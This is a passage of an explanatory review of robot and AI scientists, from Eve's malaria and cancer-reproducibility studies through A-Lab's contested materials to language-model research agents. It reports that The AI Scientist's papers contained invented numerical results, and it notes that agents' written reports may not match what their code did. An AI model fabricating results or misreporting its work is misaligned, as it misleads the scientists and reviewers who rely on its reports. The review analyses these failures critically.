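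This is reasonable evidence that the method can save money, but it was compared with a fairly weak alternative, screening everything in a fixed random order. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't try simpler ways of putting promising compounds first, such as sorting the library by chemical diversity. With the 2004 robot, the saving over random choice was much larger than the saving over a simple rule. Coley and colleagues put Eve among systems that need perhaps two to ten times fewer experiments, in a library small enough to test completely. *DrugGym*, a later testbed for the economics of drug discovery, notes that it has been difficult to quantify how much time and money predictive models save, and its own estimates also come from simulations.

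| Part of the work | Evidence for its contribution |
|---|---|
| Yeast test, designed by people | 23 of 36 hits killed or severely slowed a living parasite |
| Screening and retesting by Eve | Found TNP-470 |
| Active learning by Eve | Three physical rounds; savings shown in simulation |
| Enzyme tests by people | Confirmed that TNP-470 blocks parasite DHFR |

Some later descriptions blur these distinctions. The 2015 abstract states that the advantage of AI selection comes from "econometric modelling", and *Genesis* (2024), a paper from King's group about a later robot, keeps that qualification. But Musslick and colleagues, including King, write that Eve "identified chemical compounds that outperformed standard drug screening", which describes a simulated saving as a property of real compounds. The University of Cambridge announced the malaria finding alongside a quotation from Stephen Oliver,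 one of the researchers, crediting Eve's artificial intelligence with reducing the cost and time of screening. A reader could easily conclude from this that the AI had picked out TNP-470.

According to King's 2026 survey, Eve demonstrated "autonomous, data-driven, closed-loop experimental search". The three physical rounds support a modest version of that claim, but the drug finding doesn't support it at all. An auditor can avoid this confusion by asking what would have happened without the credited component. For the learning loop, a fair test would give two copies of the robot the same budget, let one learn while the other follows a simple rule, and compare their confirmed hits.

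### Triclosan, and an experiment that separated two explanations

*Genesis* instead names triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in some toothpastes, as Eve's most significant discovery. Triclosan came from the same library of approved drugs, so active learning played no part in finding it either.

Scientists had known since 2001 that triclosan stops *P. falciparum* from growing in the laboratory. They assumed that it blocked an enzyme called enoyl reductase, as it does in bacteria. But later work showed that the parasite doesn't need enoyl reductase while it lives in red blood cells, where triclosan nevertheless harms it. Something else had to explain the effect. Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018), in *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action*, proposed DHFR and gave four kinds of evidence:

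- **Yeast.** Triclosan slowed strains with parasite DHFR but not the strain with human DHFR. The researchers confirmed this by hand on agar plates.
- **Purified enzymes.** The IC50 was about 0.78 µM for *P. vivax* DHFR and 17.2 µM for human DHFR, a 22-fold difference.
- **Living parasites.** *P. falciparum* that carried the human DHFR gene tolerated triclosan better than ordinary parasites did.
- **Computer models.** Triclosan appeared to bind more tightly to the parasite enzymes than to the human one.

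The experiment on living parasites is the most informative, because the two explanations predict different results. A parasite with a spare, resistant DHFR should survive better if triclosan kills by blocking DHFR, but no better if it kills by blocking enoyl reductase. Adam never ran this kind of experiment on BCY1, the gene it probably misjudged.

The DHFR explanation may also account for the conflicting results that laboratories had reported for triclosan. Malaria researchers often insert the human DHFR gene into parasites as a marker, so they can pick out the modified ones with pyrimethamine. Those parasites would also resist triclosan.

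Bilsland and colleagues conclude that triclosan blocks both ordinary and drug-resistant DHFR in both species, but they could purify only the ordinary *P. vivax* enzyme, so the claim about resistant forms rests on yeast and computer models. The models are the weakest evidence because their binding energies differ by only 0.67 to 0.99 kcal/mol, which corresponds to a three- to fivefold preference for the parasite enzymes. Human DHFR also gave living parasites only partial protection from triclosan, perhaps because many of the cells made too little of it.

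The new finding was how triclosan works against malaria. Musslick and colleagues instead say the discovery was that triclosan "may aid against malaria", which was already known.

### What became of the two leads

Neither compound appears to have reached clinical trials as a malaria drug. By 2018, experiments with triclosan in infected mice had given contradictory results, and Bilsland and colleagues thought chemists might need to modify the molecule so that enough of it reached the parasite.

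Later researchers have mostly pursued other ideas. *Structure-Based Design and Pharmacophore-Based Virtual Screening of Combinatorial Library of Triclosan Analogues* still targets enoyl reductase, and notes that triclosan's possible harmful effects need investigation. In *Contact-mediated triclosan delivery for transmission blocking of Plasmodium in Anopheles stephensi*, Jeena, Kumar and colleagues (2026) put mosquitoes in triclosan-coated glass bottles, then fed them infected blood. The treatment reduced one stage of the parasite inside the mosquitoes by up to 86%. They cite the DHFR finding, but their experiments used a rodent parasite and looked for a different mechanism. *Methionine aminopeptidase 2 is a key regulator of apoptotic like cell death* reports using TNP-470 against another parasite, *Leishmania*, but to block MetAP2 rather than DHFR.

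This does not refute Eve's findings, since most early leads fail for reasons enzyme tests cannot detect. The claims about DHFR can be true even if neither compound helps a patient.

### Eve checks the cancer literature

The group later used Eve to check what other scientists had published. Roper and colleagues ran text-mining software on 12,260 papers about breast cancer and extracted 35,925 statements that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. They kept statements that paired a gene in two computer models of breast cancer with a compound that was easy to buy. People then selected the statements about cancer drugs and common dietary supplements, which left 74. These were not a random sample, so the results can't give a failure rate for cancer research as a whole.

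The hypotheses in this study came from the literature, the software did not revise them, and people carried out some of the laboratory steps, so Eve did not work as a robot scientist. "By robot" in the paper's title refers mainly to handling liquids and cells.

Two teams tested the statements months apart in the same laboratory, using similar but not identical protocols. They used two lines of breast cancer cells, MCF7 (which has receptors for the hormone oestrogen) and MDA-MB-231 (which lacks them). The teams exposed the cells to each drug at 10 µM for 24 hours and measured how much RNA the gene produced, compared with a reference gene.

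For each drug and gene, the researchers counted how many repeats went up and how many went down. If the drug has no effect, either direction is equally likely, so the probability that all n repeats agree is

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

In a sign test, five repeats that agree give a p-value of 0.0625, which misses the usual 5% threshold, and six give 0.031, which passes. The test makes few assumptions about the data, but it ignores the size of a change, so a tiny but consistent effect passes as easily as a large one.

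| Outcome | Statements |
|---|---|
| Significant change for at least one team in at least one cell line ("repeatable") | 43 |
| Published direction confirmed in the same cell line ("reproducible") | 6 |
| Published for MCF7, confirmed in MDA-MB-231 ("robust") | 4 |
| Published for some other system, confirmed in either line ("robust") | 12 |

The last three rows add up to the paper's figure of 22 reproducible or robust statements. One statement, that the drug SAHA lowers the activity of the gene CCND1, appears in two of the rows, so there are 21 different statements.

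### What the 43 and the 22 mean

"Repeatable" meant only that one team had found a significant change in one cell line, even if it didn't match the published change. In 13 of the 43 repeatable cases, the change went in the opposite direction from the one people found when they read the original paper.

Each statement also had up to four chances to pass, with two teams and two cell lines. If no drug had any effect, as many as 14 of the 74 statements could still pass by luck. Some of the individual results are far too strong to be explained by luck, but a weak result in a single test deserves caution.

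The directions give a rough check on how well the literature predicted Eve's results. For 35 of the 43 statements, the original paper gave a clear direction and Eve's significant results all pointed one way. Eve's results agreed with the paper in 22 of these cases and disagreed in 13. The 22 are the 21 confirmed statements and one that the researchers left out, apparently because the original experiment used modified cells. Coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about 17% of the time, so these results as a group are only weak evidence that the published directions were right. Agreement was somewhat higher, at seven cases out of ten, when Eve used the same cell line as the paper.

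The two teams' results also rarely matched. One team had significant results for 36 statements and the other for nine, and only two statements were significant for both teams in the same cell line. Both teams confirmed one of these, about SAHA and CCND1, in both cell lines, making it the best-supported result in the study. The other, about the drug etoposide and the gene p53, came out in the opposite direction to the published finding every time. The number of repeats may partly explain the gap between the teams, since the team with more significant results had at least 16 repeats in one test. The teams shared a robot, but King told the University of Cambridge that the most important difference was that "it matters who does the experiment, because every person is different".

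### What counts as a failure

Eve tested 74 individual statements from 64 papers, but the university announced that "22 papers" out of 74 were reproducible. Testing one statement from a paper doesn't show whether the whole paper is sound.

King also cautioned that a failed test doesn't show that a result is irreproducible. Roper and colleagues make the same point, although their printed sentence has lost a "not" and so states the opposite. They give several reasons why a true statement might fail:

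- Cells with the same name can differ between laboratories.
- The original protocol may have differed from Eve's.
- Eve's own results may be wrong.
- Some papers measured a protein, while Eve measured RNA, and the two don't always change together.

Dose is another likely reason. One of the original papers reported that resveratrol raises or lowers the activity of the gene TXNIP depending on the concentration, but Eve used only one concentration.

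A statement can also fail because the software misread the paper it came from. People checked the original papers for the 43 statements with significant results and found that the software had misread four. The researchers describe no such check of the other 31. If the error rate was the same, about three of those 31 failed statements were never published claims.

Two of the misread statements, about the plant compound silibinin, described real changes in Eve's cells, with very small p-values. Roper and colleagues call these serendipitous discoveries. They also show that Eve can get a significant result without a true published claim to test. The researchers could have measured how often this happens by testing drug-gene pairs that no paper had linked. They could also have measured how often Eve misses a true effect by testing pairs that many laboratories had confirmed. Without those two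 rates, nobody can tell how many of the unconfirmed statements are false.

### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

Fewer than a third of these published statements passed, and scientists use each other's unreproduced results all the time, so it may seem unfair to demand that every machine-made claim be reproduced before anyone relies on it. But the 2022 study can't settle whether machines already do as well as people, because it tested only claims that people had published. A fair comparison would put human and machine claims through the same procedure, with the same controls.

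A better argument for a stricter standard is that machines can produce far more claims and can repeat one mistake in all of them. Separate laboratories are less likely to all make the same mistake.

A stricter standard is also easier to defend if checking is cheap. Roper and colleagues estimate that a larger automated system could test all 35,925 statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. They report that a project to reproduce cancer studies by hand cost $52,574 per completed paper, though that work included repeating each paper's main results and corresponding with the original researchers. The $278 estimate covers only simple claims that fit one standard experiment. It is also for a system that did not yet exist, and testing the 74 statements took about 18 months.

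The study also shows that checking a machine's claims against the literature, as Adam's builders did, is an imperfect test. When a claim contradicts a single paper, the paper may be wrong. Agreement with a single paper is also weaker support for a claim than agreement with a result that several laboratories have confirmed.

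## 2023 onward: the dispute over A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023 a group in Berkeley, California, reported in *Nature* that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists soon objected that A-Lab had misread its measurements and that none of the compounds was new. By January 2026 *Nature* had corrected the paper and dropped the word "novel" from its title.

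### How A-Lab worked

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a closed loop for making inorganic powders, mostly oxides and phosphates. The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal properties. It picked entries marked "theoretical", meaning they had no match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals. It kept compounds that should be stable, or nearly so, and should not react with air. After the team checked which ingredients were available, 58 targets remained.

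For each target, a model trained on published recipes chose ingredients that had been used to make similar materials, and another model set the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half of the product was the target, an active-learning program identified which pairs of ingredients had reacted and searched for a better route. The first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, stalled at two intermediate compounds that had little energy to release by reacting further. A-Lab found a route through a different intermediate that had almost ten times as much energy to release.

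A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and by its own analysis 37% produced their target. Recipes based on the literature accounted for 35 of the 41 compounds, and active learning for the other six.

### Reading a diffraction pattern

A crystal contains evenly spaced layers of atoms. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. Their positions follow Bragg's law,

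λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms are where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

A-Lab identified its products in two steps. A neural network compared the measured pattern with simulated patterns and proposed which compounds were present. A second program then used Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern those compounds should produce and adjusts details such as layer spacing and proportions until it fits the measurements as closely as possible. The usual score is

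Rwp = √[ Σ w(observed − calculated)² / Σ w(observed)² ]

where the sums run over every angle measured and w gives precise readings more weight. A low score means that the proposed structure fits the data, but another structure may fit equally well. The score can also hide an important mistake, because leaving out one small peak barely changes it.

Small peaks can be the only sign of whether a crystal is ordered. Two metals in a crystal can occupy fixed positions or be mixed at random over the same positions, just as black and white floor tiles can alternate or be laid in random order on the same grid, with the same number of each colour.

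The target Mg₃NiO₄ shows the difference. In the predicted, ordered crystal, layers whose metal atoms are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium, and the sequence repeats every 4.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). By Bragg's law, this spacing should produce a peak at a 2θ angle of 21.1° with a standard copper X-ray source. In the disordered crystal, all the layers are the same on average, so reflections from neighbouring layers cancel and the peak disappears. The measured pattern had no peak at that angle.

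The spacing also matched a known material. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.1718 for pure nickel oxide. The sample's spacing was 4.2031, so the share of nickel was about

(4.214 − 4.2031) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

This is close to the one-quarter in the formula Mg₃NiO₄. The sample had the right composition, but it was an ordinary mixed oxide that chemists had studied for years.

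The way the team chose its targets made this kind of mistake likely. The Materials Project's calculations put a whole atom at each position, so the database has no disordered compounds. It can, however, contain an ordered version of a disordered material that chemists have known for decades, and that version appears never to have been made. Adam's software made a similar mistake when it treated information missing from its database as unknown to scientists.

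### What the critics found

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 compounds: A-Lab's 41 and two that people had obtained with extra grinding or heat. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of these as successes and seven as partial successes, because the target made up less than the required 50% of the product. The headline figure of 41 therefore included all seven partial successes.

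The critics found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 claimed successes.

| Problem | Cases out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit, often missing strong peaks | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆: a mixture of four known substances, two of them unreacted ingredients, fits better |
| The fitted structure is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄: the team fitted a disordered structure |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is known | 24 | Five lead–antimony oxides that chemists described in the 1980s |
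| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

Some of A-Lab's X-ray measurements could not have settled whether the metals in its compounds were ordered. In three of the lead–antimony oxides, the metals that might be ordered scatter X-rays so similarly that ordering would be very hard to detect. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal ordering is at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

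Leeman and colleagues accept that A-Lab probably made three compounds as predicted, a success rate of 5%, but other researchers had already reported all three. CaFe₂P₂O₉, A-Lab's main example of active learning, is the only one of the 43 compounds in which Leeman and colleagues found no significant fault.

The critique has limits too. Leeman and colleagues recovered the data by tracing published graphs, did not know the instrument's settings, and did not refit all 43 patterns. They do not call their fits definitive. For many compounds, they showed that known materials could explain the pattern, which undermines the claim of a discovery but doesn't prove that the target was absent.

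The researchers were partly responsible for the errors. When the automatic fit was poor and they suspected disorder, they substituted a disordered structure themselves and still counted the target as made.

The team had also tested its refinement program only lightly. According to the supplement from Szymanski and colleagues, the team trained the program on eight patterns of a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The program recovered the right proportions, but this was a very easy known-answer test for a program that would then judge products that together contained 33 elements. Its training also rewarded it for lowering Rwp in few steps, not for identifying the right substance.

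### The reply and the correction

Leeman and colleagues report that the A-Lab group, led by Gerbrand Ceder, first conceded that the system fell short of human standards but said it still offered "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". The critics also rejected this claim, because they thought the data did not prove that A-Lab had made the targets.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues went further in their formal *Author Correction* to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They refitted the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data and reclassified four as inconclusive.

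| | 2023 version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made by A-Lab | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%), with four more inconclusive |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Earlier reports | None known for 52 targets | Same or closely related compounds listed for 44 targets |

The corrected set of 36 successes differs from the 36 that the critics examined, which included the two compounds people had helped to make.

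The corrected supplement lists no earlier literature for 13 targets. The original paper reported that A-Lab made four of these, compared with 36 of the 44 that had a known relative. Its high success rate therefore came mostly from materials that people had already made in some form. These successes are useful evidence that A-Lab can follow a sensible recipe, much as Adam's rediscoveries served as accidental positive controls, but they are weak evidence of how often it can make something new. Leeman and colleagues dispute all four of the reported successes that had no earlier literature. They call the fits for three of them too poor to be evidence, and say the data cannot show whether the fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, contains calcium in the claimed structure.

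The two sides now agree on much. Ceder's team no longer claims that the compounds were new to science, and accepts that the software needs to get better at interpreting mixed samples and should have access to other kinds of measurement. The critics were impressed that robots could do the laborious steps and that software could propose reasonable recipes.

The A-Lab team and Leeman and colleagues still disagree about what counts as making the target. In the corrected article, the team counts a disordered version as a success if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected that view, because ordering can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. The team's definition is reasonable for testing whether A-Lab can make a given composition. But someone who wanted the predicted compound for its calculated properties might not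 get those properties from the disordered version.

The team also says that for each of its 36 successes, it could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. This addresses the critics' complaint that the original analysis had not ruled out known materials, although for some compounds the "target" is now the known disordered version.

### Who checked, and when

Before publishing, King's group assayed three of Adam's proteins and looked up all 20 genes, and so caught the probable mistake about BCY1. Ceder's team had people look at some of the poor fits, but outsiders did the decisive examination after the paper had passed peer review.

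An earlier check could have been as simple as searching for disordered relatives of each target compound, which would have required no new experiments. Leeman and colleagues recommend comparing each pattern with known compounds that could plausibly form from the same ingredients, fitting both ordered and disordered structures, and measuring which elements the product contains. Elemental measurements can mislead when the sample is a mixture, because they give an average for the whole powder. Neutron diffraction can help when two metals scatter X-rays similarly.

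As with BCY1, the mistake came from failing to test an alternative explanation. A-Lab's data often fitted an ordered compound, but nobody had adequately checked whether a disordered one fitted as well. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error", and in A-Lab's case this one oversight affected two-thirds of the claimed successes.

Publishing the evidence helped critics check A-Lab's claims. A-Lab's graphs and structure files were far less detailed than Adam's record, but any crystallographer could read them. Critics could see by eye in the graphs that peaks were missing, and could tell from the files that the team had fitted a different structure from the one it predicted.

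### Keeping the robots running

A-Lab also needs people for its physical work. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that a jammed rack, a spill or an empty container can halt the overnight run. A graduate student gets an alert and can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. Sisson puts A-Lab's pace at about 100 times that of a human researcher, though people still refine the machines and set the direction of the research.

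The supplement gives figures for 2,455 samples over a year and a half. Faults occurred at an average rate of about 3.9%, and 89% of them were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. About 0.5% of samples were lost to broken crucibles. If the 3.9% applies separately to each of the five tasks a sample goes through, and the faults are independent, about 18% of samples would have at least one fault (1 − 0.961⁵). The fault rate generally fell as the team learned what could go wrong.

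Other laboratories have similar trouble getting from a plan to a finished experiment. R&D World describes tests of AutoLabs, which lets scientists give a laboratory robot instructions in ordinary language. The software loaded its instructions every time for four of five experiments, but the robot fully carried out only two of the five. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) reports that robots in most self-driving laboratories handle objects without detecting or correcting errors as they happen, so they may carry on with a spoiled sample.

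A jam stops the machine, but a misidentified compound triggers no alert, because A-Lab classifies faults only as mechanical or communication problems. The error can also affect later experiments, because A-Lab saves the reactions it infers and uses them to decide which recipes to skip. Its list of learned reactions includes one that produces KMn₃O₆, although Leeman and colleagues think the product was probably one or more known compounds of the same elements. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that the software generally identifies a reaction's main product reliably, which is mostly what it needs to choose the next recipe.

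## 2024 to 2026: language-model agents choose questions and write their own analyses

A-Lab could make powders and Eve could screen compounds, but neither could decide to study something else. Since 2024, several companies and research groups have built language-model agents that take a goal in ordinary English and decide what to investigate and how. In checks so far, these agents have done better at reporting calculations and measurements than at judging what a result means or whether it is new.

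### How the agents are built

Adam's builders wrote separate programs to form hypotheses, plan experiments and analyse growth curves. In a language-model agent, one general-purpose model does nearly all of these jobs. The software around it supplies a goal and tools, such as a search engine for scientific papers and a computer that runs code. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next step, and this continues until it produces a report. Larger systems run many copies of the model with different instructions, so that one copy proposes a hypothesis and another criticises it.

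| | Adam | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Question | People fixed it: which genes encode the orphan enzymes | The agent narrows down a broad goal |
| Background knowledge | A hand-built model and a frozen database | Training text, plus papers the agent finds |
| Hypothesis | A logical statement linking a gene to an enzyme | A sentence in ordinary language |
| Analysis | A statistical procedure that people wrote beforehand | Code the agent writes as it goes |
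| Conclusion | "Confirmed" or "denied" | A report in prose |

Adam's probable mistake about BCY1 arose because its model could not represent the gene's regulatory role. A language-model agent can represent that role and could find it in a database within seconds, but the design does not require it to look. The agent's record is also less closely tied to its reasoning than Adam's was, because the agent writes its report separately, and the report may not match what its code did.

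### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist in August 2024. The system worked on machine learning, where experiments run on computers and need no laboratory. People supplied a small working program as a template. The system proposed changes to it, searched a database of papers to see whether each idea was new, edited and ran the code, and wrote a paper, which a language model then reviewed. King classes it with agentic systems, which carry out computational research but need not interact with the physical world.

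Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Five of its 12 experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors. With so few experiments, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 72%. Some of the experiments that ran were misleading, including one whose method was meant to save energy but used more computing resources.

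The system also judged novelty poorly. It labelled micro-batching, a standard way of splitting training data into smaller portions, as a new idea. Its papers had a median of five citations, and only five of the 34 works they cited dated from 2020 or later. Some papers contained placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here", and some contained invented numerical results.

The invented numbers are a more serious problem for an auditor than the crashes, because a made-up figure looks like any other figure. Adam's software took its measurements from a database, so it could repeat a number by mistake in its record but could not make one up. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to a rushed undergraduate's work, but were impressed that the system could produce one for $6 to $15 with about three and a half hours of human involvement.

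The successor, The AI Scientist-v2 (2025), no longer needed a template and explored many versions of an experiment in a branching search. With the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-made. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. People chose the workshop and the papers to submit, but did not edit the text.

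The acceptance was weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Sakana said such workshops accept 60% to 70% of papers, compared with 20% to 30% for the main conference, and judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. Even if each paper had a one-in-five chance, at least one of three would get in about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). Reviewers also mostly judge the written paper and seldom rerun the code, so a good score doesn't show that the results are right.

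The systems of 2024 and 2025 are no longer current. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that a failure measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science.

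Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. Their result is encouraging, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate in the unchecked part unless they chose what to check at random. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output.

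### Robin and Co-Scientist

Computer experiments are easy to repeat, but medical hypotheses need laboratory tests. Two systems presented in *Nature* on 19 May 2026 had their hypotheses tested this way. *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents* (2026) describes both sets of results.

Robin, a system built by FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, has two agents that search the literature and a third, Finch, that analyses data. Its task was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, Finch analysed the results, and Robin used the analysis to propose what to test next.

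Robin's best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Cells treated with ripasudil cleared 1.89 times as much debris as cells that received only the solvent. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity, and the activity of the gene ABCA1 had risen threefold. Researchers already suspected that this gene plays a part in the disease being studied.

Human analysts who worked from the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions. This is a useful check on the analysis, but it can't reveal a fault in the cells or the experiment, because the fault would affect both analyses. The ABCA1 result also doesn't show whether the gene causes the improvement or merely changes alongside it. Testing whether ripasudil still works when ABCA1 is blocked would help answer that question. As with Eve's compounds, better performance in a dish is only indirect evidence that a drug will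 help patients, and Robin's developers say that its proposals still need the usual preclinical and clinical testing.

Google's Co-Scientist uses agents built on the company's Gemini models to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. One of its tasks was to find existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Without further human input, it proposed KIRA6, which blocks the stress-response enzyme IRE1α and which nobody had tested against this cancer. In the best laboratory result, KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at a concentration 18 times lower than the one that harmed healthy cells.

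The test supports the claim that KIRA6 kills these cells, but it doesn't show why. Mahameed and colleagues had reported in 2019 that KIRA6 also strongly inhibits KIT, a different protein that drives some leukaemias. Inhibiting either IRE1α or KIT could explain the deaths, just as either a missing glutaminase or disturbed regulation could explain how Adam's BCY1 strain grew. Testing KIRA6 on cells that lack IRE1α would help separate the two explanations, since it should harm them much less if inhibiting IRE1α is what kills the cells.

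Another task was a known-answer test, in which Google asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had already found the answer but not yet published it. The system ranked their explanation first. New Scientist later reported that the system had been working with a 2023 paper by the same team, which contained an important part of the answer. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces.

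The system still did useful work in putting the pieces together, but the test was easier than it first appeared. It also shows how hard it has become to hide an answer from the system being tested. In 2004 King's group could delete a gene's function from a small logical model, but nobody can confidently remove a known finding from a language model trained on much of the scientific literature.

In a commentary published with the two papers, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine noted that the hypotheses that passed their tests mostly recombined known facts, and considered it an open question whether such systems can go further. Finding a new use for an old drug always involves recombination, so it isn't a defect in itself. But it makes novelty a matter of degree, and it makes the agent depend on the accuracy of the facts it combines. When Eve tested 74 published statements about breast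 cancer, fewer than a third held up. Both development teams want their systems to have better access to negative and unpublished results, which could help.

Robin's developers estimate that it cuts the time for reading, planning and analysis in one cycle of discovery from about 900 hours to less than two. The estimate excludes growing and testing the cells. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, accept that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but describe the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". People still do the laboratory work for most of these systems, although a group at Chalmers has begun to connect language models to King's yeast robots.

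### Kosmos and the statements that fail

Most checks of AI research test whether one chosen finding holds up. The evaluation of Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in November 2025, instead measured how many of the statements in its reports were accurate.

A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective. Over a run of up to 12 hours, some of its agents analyse the data while others read papers, and all of them share a structured record of their findings. According to *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery* (Mitchener and colleagues, 2025), an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. No user could check all of that, so Kosmos's report links each statement to the code or paper behind it. Independent scientists rated 102 statements.

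| Kind of statement | Rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation that combines results | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All statements | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

The overall accuracy of 79.4% makes the reports look more dependable than they are, because readers usually care most about the interpretations, and more than two in five of those were wrong. The sample is small, so the true accuracy for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 80%.

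Accumulated errors may explain part of the gap. If an interpretation depends on one data analysis and one claim from the literature, and errors in the two are independent, both would be right about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). About 30% of such interpretations would therefore rest on a mistaken analysis or claim. The rest of the gap could be due to faulty reasoning or, with only 19 statements, chance.

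The links are also less useful for checking interpretations. A reader can rerun the code behind a number or open the paper behind a citation. But if Kosmos concludes that one protein causes a disease because two quantities rise together, the conclusion may be wrong even if every link leads to a correct result. Adam's record of BCY1 had the same weakness.

Edison Scientific warns that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. The company says it often runs the system several times on the same objective. Repeated runs are a sensible way to explore a dataset, but anyone judging the best report needs to know how many reports it was chosen from.

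Edison highlights seven discoveries by Kosmos. It presents four as new, and the other three match findings in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos did not open during its runs. Those three are useful as known-answer tests, although Kosmos's language model may still have seen the same material in training. Edison's collaborators estimated that one run did the equivalent of six months of their own work, but that is an opinion about effort saved and doesn't measure accuracy.

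Nobody has put all these systems through the same test, so their error rates can't be compared directly, but they tend to make similar kinds of mistakes. Calculations are wrong least often, provided the code runs, and are the easiest to check. Explanations of why something happened are wrong more often, and cell experiments like those for Robin and Co-Scientist often fit several explanations. Claims of novelty are harder still to check, because they are claims about everything other people know.

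### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system is mainly about novelty. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, includes a run of repeated DNA, as does the new system.

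*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the team asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

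The finding came from a side investigation. An agent reading the DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

How much people contributed to the discovery depends on where one considers it to end. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares Anthropic's accounts. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system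 "mostly, though not entirely".

These accounts are compatible if the discovery was noticing the repeats, which happened in the first phase, but less so if it includes the later analysis. An auditor would also want to know what happened to the other 18 reports, since one success among 19 would support a different conclusion about the agents than 15 would.

The evidence for ART also varies a lot from one statement to the next.

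| Statement | Evidence by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Repeats lie next to the enzyme's gene | Visible in the DNA sequences, so others can recount them |
| Infected cells copy the repeats into short RNAs | Laboratory tests, plus published data in which these were up to 8% of a virus's RNA |
| The enzyme is active and acts on those RNAs | Not shown |
| The system edits genes or does some other job | Unknown |

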